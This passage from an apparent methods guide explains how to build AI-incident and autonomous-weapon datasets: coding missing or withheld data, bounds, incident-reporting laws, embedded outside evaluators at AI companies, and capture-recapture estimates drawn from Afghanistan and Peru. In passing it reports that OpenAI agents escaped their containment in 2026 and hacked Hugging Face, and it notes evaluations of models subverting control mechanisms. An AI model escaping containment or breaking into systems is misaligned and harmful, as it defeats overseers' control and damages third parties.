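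The threat of enforcement makes some statements more useful than others. A company that exaggerates in a filing to investors risks a fraud case, so a cautious statement in the filing should usually be given more weight than a bold claim on the product page.

### What companies told the AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* has eight safety fields for each of its 30 agents and reports no public information for 135 of the 240 fields (56%). The share with no information was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

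Companies published more evidence of ability than of safety. Nine of the 30 agents had published scores on capability tests, but 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. The researchers see this as a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad safety principles but little of the evidence needed to judge risk. An empty field doesn't show that a company did no testing, so the codebook needs a code that makes this clear.

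A filled-in field can also be weak evidence. HubSpot advertises that an outside firm tested the security of its Breeze agents, but the Index's researchers found no published methods or results, so the entry doesn't show that Breeze is secure. Most of the Index's other entries record what companies say too, because its researchers ran no tests.

Before publication, the researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded at all, and 4 of 30 gave substantive comments. The response rate was higher for the 2024 index, which the researchers attribute to the academic groups it included. Each record should show whether the company replied and what changed as a result, because silence doesn't mean a company agrees with its entry.

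### Letting vendors correct their entries

Vendors know their products better than outsiders do, so asking them is an easy way to find mistakes. It is also fair to give a company a chance to respond before publishing that it has no safety tests. The catalogue and the Index both invite corrections from anyone.

Companies may correct only the errors that make them look bad, in which case wider participation would make a list more accurate but also more biased. Suppose a list covers 30 agents, each from a different company, and every record has one flattering and one unflattering error. If four companies correct only the unflattering errors, 30 flattering and 26 unflattering errors remain, so the list is only slightly biased. If all 30 companies do so, the number of errors falls by half, from 60 to 30, but every remaining error favors a vendor.

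To counter this, the builder can use the time vendors save them to look for errors that flatter the vendors, for example by checking a random sample of favorable entries against independent sources. The builder should give every vendor the same questions and deadline, and let none of them approve or block an entry. If a company sends a public document showing that a date or feature is wrong, the builder can correct the field. An assurance alone is a new vendor claim and supports grade 1 at most.

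The builder should never overwrite the old claim. If STM had asked for a correction in July 2021 and an editor had replaced the Kargu-2's "autonomous and manual modes" with "human in the loop", readers would no longer know that the company had advertised an autonomous mode. The Index's researchers archived every web source they linked to, so the evidence survives if a company edits its site. Watts and Bode's catalogue gives web addresses that worked on January 5, 2023, so a reader who finds a changed page today may have no way to check the original wording.

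## Recording what is secret or undisclosed

Companies and armed forces leave a great deal out of what they publish, either because they keep it secret or because they never write it up. A dataset builder usually can't fill these gaps but can mark them, so that users don't mistake an empty field for a "no".

### Unknown systems, hidden features and hidden use

Suppose an air force owns a drone that it has never shown in public. No dataset has a record of it, and readers cannot tell that it is missing. If the air force flies the drone at a parade but says nothing about its software, the drone gets a record with an empty field for target selection. If the air force also advertises the software but refuses to say whether crews switched it on in last month's strikes, the field for autonomous use is empty instead.

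Careful coding helps when a known system's features or use are secret, because the coder can see the empty field and explain it. Coders can't do this for a drone that nobody outside the air force has heard of, because it has no entry in the dataset. The dataset's builders can at best estimate how many such systems exist.

### Identical drones, different software

An expert who sees a photograph of a howitzer can estimate its caliber, and from that roughly what it can do. A photograph of a drone is less informative, because the part that would select a target is software. Suppose an army buys 200 drones of one model, all with the same camera, processor and radio. Half only fly where a pilot steers them. The other half also run a program that compares the camera image with stored pictures of vehicles and steers toward a match. Someone classifying one of these drones for a dataset can't tell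 from a photograph which kind it is.

A drone without a camera or similar sensor can't recognize vehicles, so investigators can sometimes confirm from wreckage that a feature was absent. They can rarely confirm that one was present, because a camera and a fast processor also help a pilot see and the drone fly steadily. A radio is evidence that an operator could have sent commands, but not that anyone did. Investigators could learn more from the drone's memory, but the maker may have encrypted it, and a loitering munition often destroys its own memory when it hits the target.

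Governments may also withhold technical details. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, Turkey said for the record that nothing in the group's report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. The group's characterization of these weapons depends on what they can do, and source code would be some of the best evidence of that.

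It therefore makes sense to record in a separate field whether the hardware could support a function. A "yes" is much weaker than evidence of the function itself, but a "no" is strong evidence that this version of the weapon lacks it.

### Codes for an empty field

A blank cell can mean that the coder found nothing, that the feature doesn't exist, or that the coder forgot to look. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* avoids this ambiguity with three codes. "None found" means that the annotators found no public information, "None" means confirmed absence, and "Not applicable" means that the field is irrelevant to the agent. A fourth code, "Withheld", would cover information that its holder has but won't publish.

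| Code | What the coder needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None found | A dated search that turned up nothing | No source mentions safety tests |
| None | A source that shows absence | The manual states that the agent has no emergency stop |
| Not applicable | A reason the field doesn't fit | Rules for visiting websites, for an agent that never goes online |
| Withheld | Evidence that the information exists and its holder won't release it | A published test report with the scores blacked out |

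The index's annotators found no information for 227 of 1,350 fields, or 17%. The companies may never have run the test or written the policy, may have kept it private, or may have published it on a page that the annotators missed. A "withheld" label would identify some of the private cases, but only where there is evidence, such as a refusal, a redaction mark or a statement that results exist. The record should also include who withheld the information, when, and for what stated reason.

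Recording "none" takes as much care, because a company's statement that its product lacks a feature is a vendor claim and needs an evidence grade like any other.

Codes can also be lost when the data is loaded into analysis software. Recent versions of pandas, a popular Python data library, treat the word "None" in a spreadsheet file as a missing value by default. An analyst who loaded a file with the index's codes could lose every confirmed absence, while "None found" would remain as text. A builder can prevent this by using a longer code, such as "confirmed absent".

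### Calculating bounds

Suppose a dataset covers 30 products. Sources confirm that 12 have a certain feature and that 8 lack it, and nobody knows about the other 10. If none of those 10 has the feature, the share is 12/30, or 40%. If all of them have it, the share is 22/30, or 73%. As long as the 20 known answers are correct, the true share must lie between these bounds:

yes / total ≤ share ≤ (yes + unknown) / total

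Many analysts would drop the 10 unknown products and report 12 out of 20, or 60%. This assumes the feature is as common among the unknown products as among the known ones. Counting the unknown products as "no" gives 12 out of 30, or 40%. This is the lowest possible share, but readers may mistake it for the best estimate.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of unknown products, here 33 percentage points. Unlike a confidence interval, it wouldn't narrow in a bigger dataset with the same proportion of unknowns. In the AI Agent Index, where 135 of 240 safety fields have no public information, the bounds for yes-or-no questions about safety would be 56 points apart on average.

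A builder can narrow the range by making an assumption and stating it. Companies like to advertise safety features, so it may be reasonable to assume that a safety feature is no more common among the unknown products than among the known ones. Then at most 6 of the 10 unknown products have it, and the range shrinks to 40% to 60%. If the feature is embarrassing, such as sending customers' files to outside contractors, it is more plausible to assume that the feature is at least as common among the unknown products, and the range becomes 60% to 73%.

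The code "Withheld" can narrow the range too. Suppose the field records whether a company has tested its product's safety, and 4 of the 10 unknown companies say they have results but won't publish them. If the builder accepts their word that the tests took place, the bounds become 53% and 73%.

These figures describe only the 30 products on the list. If another 10 products existed in secret, the share among all 40 could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

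### What companies have to report by law

Some companies have to report incidents to the authorities, including some that no journalist hears about. The public sees only part of what they report.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order, June 2025 version | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | 5 days for the most serious crashes; monthly for many lesser crashes of automated vehicles | A spreadsheet of crashes, partly redacted |
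| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish the reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymized yearly figures from 2027 |

The American order is the most useful for an open dataset, because the road safety agency publishes data on individual crashes. The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, including some in which the driver had already taken over. It is often impossible to tell from press reports whether the system was on in that period. Companies can ask the agency to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without these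 details, a researcher may know that a car crashed in Phoenix on a certain day but not why. A coder should enter these fields as "Withheld", since the agency has the information.

The EU's reporting duty was due to apply to high-risk systems, such as some AI used in hiring or medicine, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. If there are few European reports in 2026, the timetable could therefore be the reason, rather than a lack of incidents. A separate duty, in force since August 2025, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it won't produce reports for a dataset of autonomous weapons.

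California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer's report must give the date of a "critical safety incident", explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with lawmakers and the federal government, but they are exempt from public records requests. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the first yearly report is due on January 1, 2027, so there are no official figures yet. The news outlet CalMatters (2025) notes that anonymization will hide which models were involved.

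The law also sets a high threshold for reporting. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), loss of control of a model qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said this didn't meet the threshold. California could therefore report no incidents for a year in which an AI system broke into another company. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, says the state still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

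Anonymized totals are also hard to combine with an open dataset. If California reports five incidents and an open dataset contains four that might qualify, nobody outside the state government can tell whether the four are among the five. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If all three states published anonymized totals, the same incident could appear in each, and a user who added them up would count it three times.

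### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Some companies let outsiders see confidential material and publish conclusions about it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

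*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Under the terms it describes, Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic also decides whether something belongs in a category, so it judges its own redaction requests.

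METR's first major report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

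A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4. White summarizes the report's main finding, which is that on clearly defined tasks the company's models are probably getting better about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. White also accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from Parliament.

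A dataset can record METR's finding as the conclusion of a named evaluator, code the evidence as "Withheld", and note that METR has seen it. The finding is better evidence than a company's own statement. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second expert might interpret it differently. METR is in effect a single coder whose sources no other independent coder can check. If Parliament got the full report, a second group could at least judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

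Evaluators with this access can still disagree publicly with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms and subjects differ. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions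 of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project, starting in early December, on OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. OpenAI can also request redactions of other non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected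 Transluce's conclusions.

Goodfire will help monitor training by analyzing what happens inside the models, and Mowshowitz points out that this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Because Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, they may add little to a dataset.

Critics say the program falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable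 to an employee's.

For dataset builders, the most valuable term in these agreements is the right to disclose what was left out and whether it mattered. Without it, a coder can't tell whether the evaluator never examined a question or the company removed the answer, and would have to enter "None found" in both cases.

### Models that nobody has released

Public product lists such as the AI Agent Index leave out unreleased models, but these models can do harm before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An incident dataset could therefore record the break-in while no product list included the model behind it.

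A builder could keep a separate table of unreleased models that credible sources mention. Transluce's terms, for example, confirm that OpenAI has at least one internal-only model but give almost no other details about it. Most fields in the table would be "Withheld" or "None found", so the builder should leave these models out of any percentages about products. The table would still show users that there are models beyond the listed products.

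California's government will know more than the public does. Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* puts the schedule at every three months, or another reasonable interval that the developer chooses. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

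Dataset builders sometimes receive confidential information, for instance from a company correcting its entry. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A small dataset team doesn't need six levels, but it should decide what confidential information it will accept before anyone sends it any. A coder who knows from a private email that an agent failed a safety test may judge the public evidence more harshly without noticing, so someone else should code that record.

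### The military case for secrecy

Armed forces have a better argument for secrecy than most companies, because an enemy can use what they publish. If a munition recognizes tanks by the shape of the turret and the heat of the engine, an enemy who knows this can hide turrets under nets and set out heated decoys. Even a yes or no answer can help an enemy. An enemy who knows that an operator has to approve every target through a radio link also knows that jamming the link will stop the attacks.

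The argument that disclosure helps an enemy is strongest for technical details such as radio frequencies and the images that the software looks for, which an open dataset doesn't need. It is weaker for the fact that a weapon can select targets, especially when the maker advertises this to foreign buyers, as Israel Aerospace Industries does with the Mini Harpy's "fully autonomous" option. The argument also weakens with time. Ten years after an operation, the software has probably changed several times, and a record of who or what chose the targets may be more useful to historians and courts than to an enemy.

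Secrecy also has disadvantages for the armed forces. If a government says a person approves every strike but won't let anyone check, other governments may assume the claim is false and build faster weapons of their own.

### Confidential registers and published totals

Governments could share the facts with each other instead of publishing them. The United States and Russia did this under New START, a nuclear weapons treaty that expired in February 2026. They exchanged detailed data twice a year until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States also published totals, such as 1,549 deployed Russian warheads in September 2022. A register of autonomous weapons could work similarly, with each state confidentially declaring which of its weapons can select and engage targets by themselves.

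Such a register would be harder to verify than a count of the warheads on a missile, because an army can change a drone's software as soon as the inspectors leave. States could deposit a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code calculated from the software that reveals nothing about how it works. In a later dispute, a state could show investigators the software, and they could check whether its fingerprint matched. A match would prove that the software hadn't been altered since the state deposited the fingerprint, but not that the drone had been running it.

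Confidential entries in a weapons register couldn't go into an open dataset, because readers couldn't trace them to a source. Published totals from the register would be more useful, because they could reveal gaps in the dataset. Suppose the register reports 14 weapon types that can select their own targets, and an open dataset has confirmed 11. If both are accurate and use the same definition, the dataset is missing at least three types. It could be missing more, because some of its 11 may not be in the register.

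Such a comparison fails if states choose their own definitions. Under Britain's 2017 definition, for example, a state with several weapons that attack without further human input could truthfully declare that it has no autonomous weapons. Totals by country can also reveal secrets when the numbers are small. If a country known to own only one type of loitering munition reports one autonomous weapon, others can guess which weapon it is. Governments might therefore agree to publish only a worldwide total.

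An open dataset could show that total next to its own count, with the register's definition and date. It shouldn't add the two, because many weapons would probably be in both.

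## Estimating how many cases were missed

A press-based dataset includes an incident only if someone noticed the harm, someone recognized that AI was involved, a reporter heard about it and an editor found it interesting. The losses at each step compound. Suppose people notice 800 of 1,000 incidents and recognize AI in half of those. If reporters hear of one in five of these 400 and editors publish half of those, only 40 incidents (4%) reach the press.

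### Which incidents stay out of the news

Driverless taxi crashes are unlikely to be missed at any step, because they happen in public, passersby film them and it is clear that software was driving. Other cases are easier to miss. A job applicant rejected by a program gets the same short email as one rejected by a manager, so the applicant may not know that software made the decision. A grandmother who sends money to a scammer using a clone of her grandson's voice may never learn that the voice was fake.

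Mengesha and colleagues write that news-based databases contain only a fraction of AI harms, and that they include too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread ones. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues write in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) that coverage also leans toward large companies from English-speaking countries, and they expect harms to less visible groups to be under-recorded. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that failures developers log internally and never publish are missing too.

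One of Mengesha and colleagues' case studies shows how much the number of records can differ from the number of cases. For 2025, they found 12 records of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Only six of the records concerned individual people. Most of the estimated cases probably come from composite records, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Without such statements, the database would have shown only a few cases.

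In wars, fear also keeps events out of the news. ACLED explains that militants and state forces in Afghanistan intimidated and attacked journalists, who therefore avoided reporting on violence against civilians. In remote or insurgent-held areas, the only accounts often came from the fighters.

### Press reports and military records in Afghanistan

Nils Weidmann, a political scientist, had a rare chance to check press-based data against another source. In *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data* (2015), he matched events from 2008 and 2009 that UCDP's coders had taken from international news with records in SIGACTS, a database in which US and allied forces logged incidents with GPS positions. This produced 1,077 pairs of records. The two records in each pair described the same deadly clash between the Taliban and coalition forces.

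Weidmann reports in a summary for the politics site Good Authority that only about half of the press-based locations were within 15 kilometers of the location the military recorded. The errors grew with distance from densely populated areas. They were smaller for roadside bombs than for gunfights, probably because more people can safely look at the site afterward. The two sources agreed on the number of casualties in about half of the pairs, and the press didn't consistently report more or fewer casualties than the military.

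The military records aren't perfect either. Soldiers may log dead civilians as insurgents, so Weidmann compared only the total number of casualties.

Those pairs can't show what the press missed, because every clash in them was reported in the news. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) avoids this problem by starting from military records of almost all insurgent attacks and checking which ones international news reported. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to be reported.

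This difference can create a false link between phones and violence. Suppose two districts each have 100 attacks. The press reports 60 in the district with phone coverage but 30 in the district without it, because witnesses there can't call a reporter. An analyst who has only press data would conclude that phones double the violence.

Similarly, violence in Afghanistan appeared to be more common in areas with phone coverage when Weidmann used press reports. Weidmann's summary of the article says there was no effect in the military data, but the article's abstract makes a weaker claim, attributing the apparent effect only "partly" to reporting.

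Researchers who have no military records can use a test that Weidmann proposed, which checks whether the apparent effect of phone coverage is smaller for major attacks than for minor ones. The press will probably report an attack that kills 20 people whether or not the area has coverage, so if the effect shrinks, reporting bias is a likely cause. Phones might also really help insurgents carry out small attacks but not large ones, which would produce the same pattern.

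The effect did shrink when Weidmann applied the test to an earlier study of Africa by Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach, which had linked phone coverage to violence. Hollenbach and Pierskalla defended their finding in *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data*, using further versions of the test. Another study of Afghanistan, *Mobile phone access and insurgent violence*, explains that phones could in theory increase violence by helping insurgents coordinate, or reduce it by letting civilians inform on insurgents more safely. The real effect of phones on violence is still disputed, but the difference in reporting is well supported.

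A study of AI incidents could make the same mistake. If countries with many technology reporters also use a lot of AI, their high incident counts may partly reflect the number of reporters. A sensible check would be to repeat the comparison using only fatal incidents.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it, and seeing how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, capture-recapture, also works with lists of incidents. Suppose list A has 120 incidents and list B has 80, and 40 incidents are on both. List A therefore includes half of the incidents on list B. If it also includes half of all incidents, the total is 240:

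total = (number on A × number on B) / number on both = 120 × 80 / 40 = 240

Together the lists contain 160 different incidents, so an estimated 80 are on neither. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 197 to 283 for the total number of incidents, if the method's assumptions hold.

The estimate depends on four assumptions. The lists must be independent, so that being on one doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Coders must match the records correctly. Every incident must have the same chance of being on a given list. The population must also be closed, meaning that both lists draw from the same fixed set of incidents, with the same period, places and definition of an incident.

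The table shows how errors change the estimate if the true total is 240 and the lists keep their lengths of 120 and 80.

| Situation | Apparent overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 40 | 240 |
| Both lists rely on the same newspapers | 60 | 160 |
| The editors of B copied everything from A | 80 | 120 |
| Coders overlook 10 matches | 30 | 320 |
| Coders wrongly match 10 pairs | 50 | 192 |

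If the editors of both lists read the same newspapers, an incident that those papers reported is likely to be on both lists, and one that the papers did not report is likely to be on neither. With an overlap of 60, the lists contain 140 different incidents, and the formula gives an estimate of only 20 missing incidents when 100 are actually missing.

Unequal chances of being listed have a similar effect. Suppose there are 100 prominent incidents and 200 obscure ones, and each list independently includes 80% of the prominent incidents and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 100 incidents, 66 of them shared, and the estimate is 152 instead of 300. Estimating each group separately, which statisticians call stratification, gives the correct totals of 100 prominent incidents (80 × 80 / 64) and 200 obscure ones (20 × 20 / 2). But the estimate for obscure incidents depends on only two matches,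 and a third would reduce it to 133.

The closed-population assumption fails if, for example, one list covers January to September and the other April to December. Each list then includes incidents the other couldn't have included, so the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

No version of the method can count cases that had no chance of being on any list, such as a drone that an army has kept secret.

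A third list helps detect shared sources. If A and B have far more incidents in common than either has with C, their editors may be using the same newspapers, and a statistical model can adjust for this. The adjustment still depends on the assumption that the patterns among listed incidents also apply to unlisted ones, which the lists alone can't confirm.

### Deaths in Peru

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights violations, worked with Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission to estimate deaths in the 1980 to 2000 conflict between the state and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group. *How many Peruvians have died* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003) used several lists of victims to estimate that 69,280 people had been killed or had disappeared.

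The researchers used six lists, from the commission, Peru's ombudsman, the Red Cross and three human rights organizations. A team of 18 people matched the records and found 21,951 different victims, so about two-thirds of the estimated deaths were on no list. The researchers divided Peru into 59 regions because a victim's chance of being listed varied by place. This left many regions with too few matches, so the researchers merged the four smallest lists into one.

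Killings by the Shining Path were the hardest to estimate. The commission's own list had 9,034 of them, but none of the other five lists had more than 294. With so few matches between lists, the researchers first estimated killings by the Shining Path and the state together, then subtracted an estimate for the state alone. They estimated 31,331 killings by the Shining Path and 20,458 by the state.

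The economist Silvio Rendon argued that this subtraction had distorted the results. In *Capturing Correctly* (2019), he estimated the guerrillas' killings directly and got a total of about 48,000 deaths, with 18,341 caused by the Shining Path and a much larger share by the state. In a later article, he showed that the models behind the subtraction had predicted negative numbers of killings in 26 of 58 regions. Only one region met the original team's standards.

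Manrique-Vallier and Ball, in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*, replied that Rendon's figures were untenable. They had a new list, from a government survey published in 2006, which included many killings by the guerrillas. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019) compares it with the earlier lists, using a statistical model to fill in the perpetrator where records didn't name one:

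| On the 2003 lists | In the government survey | Killings by the Shining Path |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4,340 |
| Yes | No | 6,294 |
| No | Yes | 9,002 |
| No | No | Unknown |

The documented killings add up to 19,636, which is more than Rendon's estimate for all killings, documented or not. The two-list method gives an estimate of 13,055 undocumented killings (6,294 × 9,002 / 4,340), for a total of 32,691. HRDAG warns against relying on this total because the lists weren't independent and some victims were more likely than others to be listed.

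Rendon answered that the documented count without the filled-in perpetrators, 17,687, was much closer to 18,341 than to 31,331. This is a weak argument, because documented killings are a minimum, and a good estimate should exceed them by the number nobody documented. Rendon also pointed out that the new data were provisional and might contain errors, such as missed matches, which would make the documented count too high. But HRDAG calculated that one of Rendon's estimates, 15,089, was possible only if the survey and the earlier lists shared at least 6,689 guerrilla killings, and the researchers had found 4,091 shared killings.

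The reply is convincing about Rendon's figures but doesn't justify the subtraction. Three of the original researchers later described many of the 2003 study's solutions as ad hoc and dependent on untestable assumptions. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) repeated the analysis with all seven lists, which named 34,962 different victims. Its model sorts victims into hidden groups with different chances of being on each list, so it doesn't need the subtraction.

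The researchers recommend an estimate of 58,234 deaths, with a 95% interval of 56,741 to 61,289. A second version, with weaker starting assumptions about the chance of being listed, gave 65,958. An early version that didn't divide the country into regions gave 80,562. In three regions where many lists had no victims in common, the estimate grew uncontrollably until they assumed a higher chance of being listed.

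The researchers' second estimate falls outside the recommended interval because the interval covers uncertainty within one model but not the choice between models. It therefore helps to look at how much the total changes between reasonable models as well as at the interval. The researcher who redrew the regions didn't see the estimates, to reduce the temptation to pick a convenient result.

The conclusion that the Shining Path killed more people than the state did is more reliable than any of the totals. The researchers put its probability at nearly 100% in the recommended version and about 90% in the second. The government survey also found about 13,000 victims who weren't on any of the 2003 lists, which is good evidence that many deaths were missing from them but doesn't confirm the figure of 69,280.

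### Whether the method could work for AI incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues combined two hand-edited databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, with the OECD monitor. After removing hazards and merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 were in at least one of the hand-edited databases and 6,129 were only in the OECD monitor. These totals don't show how many incidents were in both hand-edited databases, which is needed for a capture-recapture estimate.

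The estimate would depend heavily on how many incidents appear in both databases. Popchanovska and colleagues used 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and 1,478 from AIAAIC. The table applies the two-list formula to these totals, using three invented overlaps.

| Incidents in both | Different incidents listed | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,478 | 8,868 | 6,390 |
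| 400 | 2,278 | 4,434 | 2,156 |
| 800 | 1,878 | 2,217 | 339 |

Even if the overlap were known exactly, the estimate wouldn't be reliable, because the databases aren't independent. Both draw mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), and the OECD monitor uses only news. Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an AI Incident Database number or an article's web address, which suggests that some editors also consult each other's lists. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies the AI Incident Database's own records. The tracker therefore can't serve as another list, because comparing the two would suggest that nothing was missing.

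The databases also cover different populations. AIAAIC includes controversies that the AI Incident Database might reject, and these cases reduce the overlap even when neither database has missed an incident. This makes the estimate of missed cases too high, while shared news sources make it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Matching is also harder for incidents than for people. In Peru, researchers could compare names, dates of birth and places of death. An AI incident has no name, and one database may record as one long episode what another records as several events, as with the Waymo cars in Austin.

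Matching records takes considerable judgment. Allmendinger and colleagues used software to group records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and a language model to decide which ones described the same incident. But databases may date an incident by when the harm began or by when the news appeared. Where the researchers knew both the start of the harm and the date in the database, the median gap was 117 days. Two records of the same incident could therefore fall outside the 45-day window.

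The model had to keep records separate when unsure, because a wrong merge would erase an incident while a missed merge would only leave a duplicate. This rule is sensible for building a collection, but in capture-recapture every missed match makes the estimate too high. Researchers would need people to check a sample of both merged and separate records, then correct the overlap count for the errors they found.

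Company disclosures are unlikely to provide a useful list of incidents that doesn't depend on the press. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that could be compared with stock-market filings. Companies also can't report misuse they don't know about, and 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of malicious use had no named developer or deployer.

The method is more promising for narrow categories with clear boundaries. A fatal crash of a driverless car has a date, a place and a vehicle, which researchers could use to match press reports with police files and compulsory company reports. Lawsuits are easy to match too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a check of AI court cases that compared plaintiffs and defendants, removed four duplicates and left 411 cases. Results from such categories wouldn't apply to all AI incidents, because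 an unfair loan refusal is much easier to overlook than a fatal crash.

### When to withhold an estimate

Some data can't support an estimate. According to *The Agent Incident Registry*, NASA says the voluntary reports it collects on aviation safety problems can't be used to estimate how often those problems occur. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no figure if the highest plausible number is more than 100 times the lowest, as in a range of 500 to 60,000, or if experts can't agree on a range.

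A builder should also withhold a capture-recapture estimate if only a few matches support it. If two lists of 120 and 80 incidents have three matches, the estimate is 3,200, but it would be 4,800 with two matches and 2,400 with four. A builder should also withhold the estimate if nobody has measured the matching errors, if the lists use different definitions, or if reasonable models give totals that would lead readers to different conclusions.

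The builder can still publish the number of different incidents on the lists as a minimum. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats the AI Incident Database's count this way, as a "known floor". If the builder also publishes the overlap and each list's sources, others could try the calculation when a more independent list becomes available. If the lists clearly share sources but use the same definition, and people have checked the matches, the estimate is probably too low. In the example with 120 and 80 incidents, the builder could then report "at least 160 incidents, and probably more than 240".

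## Reading trends and maintaining the dataset

A chart of AI incident counts doesn't show why the count rose. More harm may be happening, more people may be using AI, reporters may be covering it more, or editors may have loosened their inclusion rule.

Suppose a dataset records 100 incidents with one type of AI agent in a year when people run it 1 million times, and 200 the next year, when they run it 4 million times. The count has doubled, but the rate has halved, from 100 incidents per million runs to 50. A charity that helps victims needs the count, while a company deciding whether to use the agent needs the rate. The number of runs is the exposure, the amount of use by which an analyst divides the count to get the rate.

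A rate is only as accurate as the incident count used to calculate it. If a dataset records 100 incidents in the first year and 200 in the second, while the rate's denominator quadruples, the recorded rate falls by half. But if the press found one in ten incidents in the first year and one in five in the second, there were 1,000 incidents in both years, and the true rate fell by three-quarters.

### What Waymo's mileage makes possible

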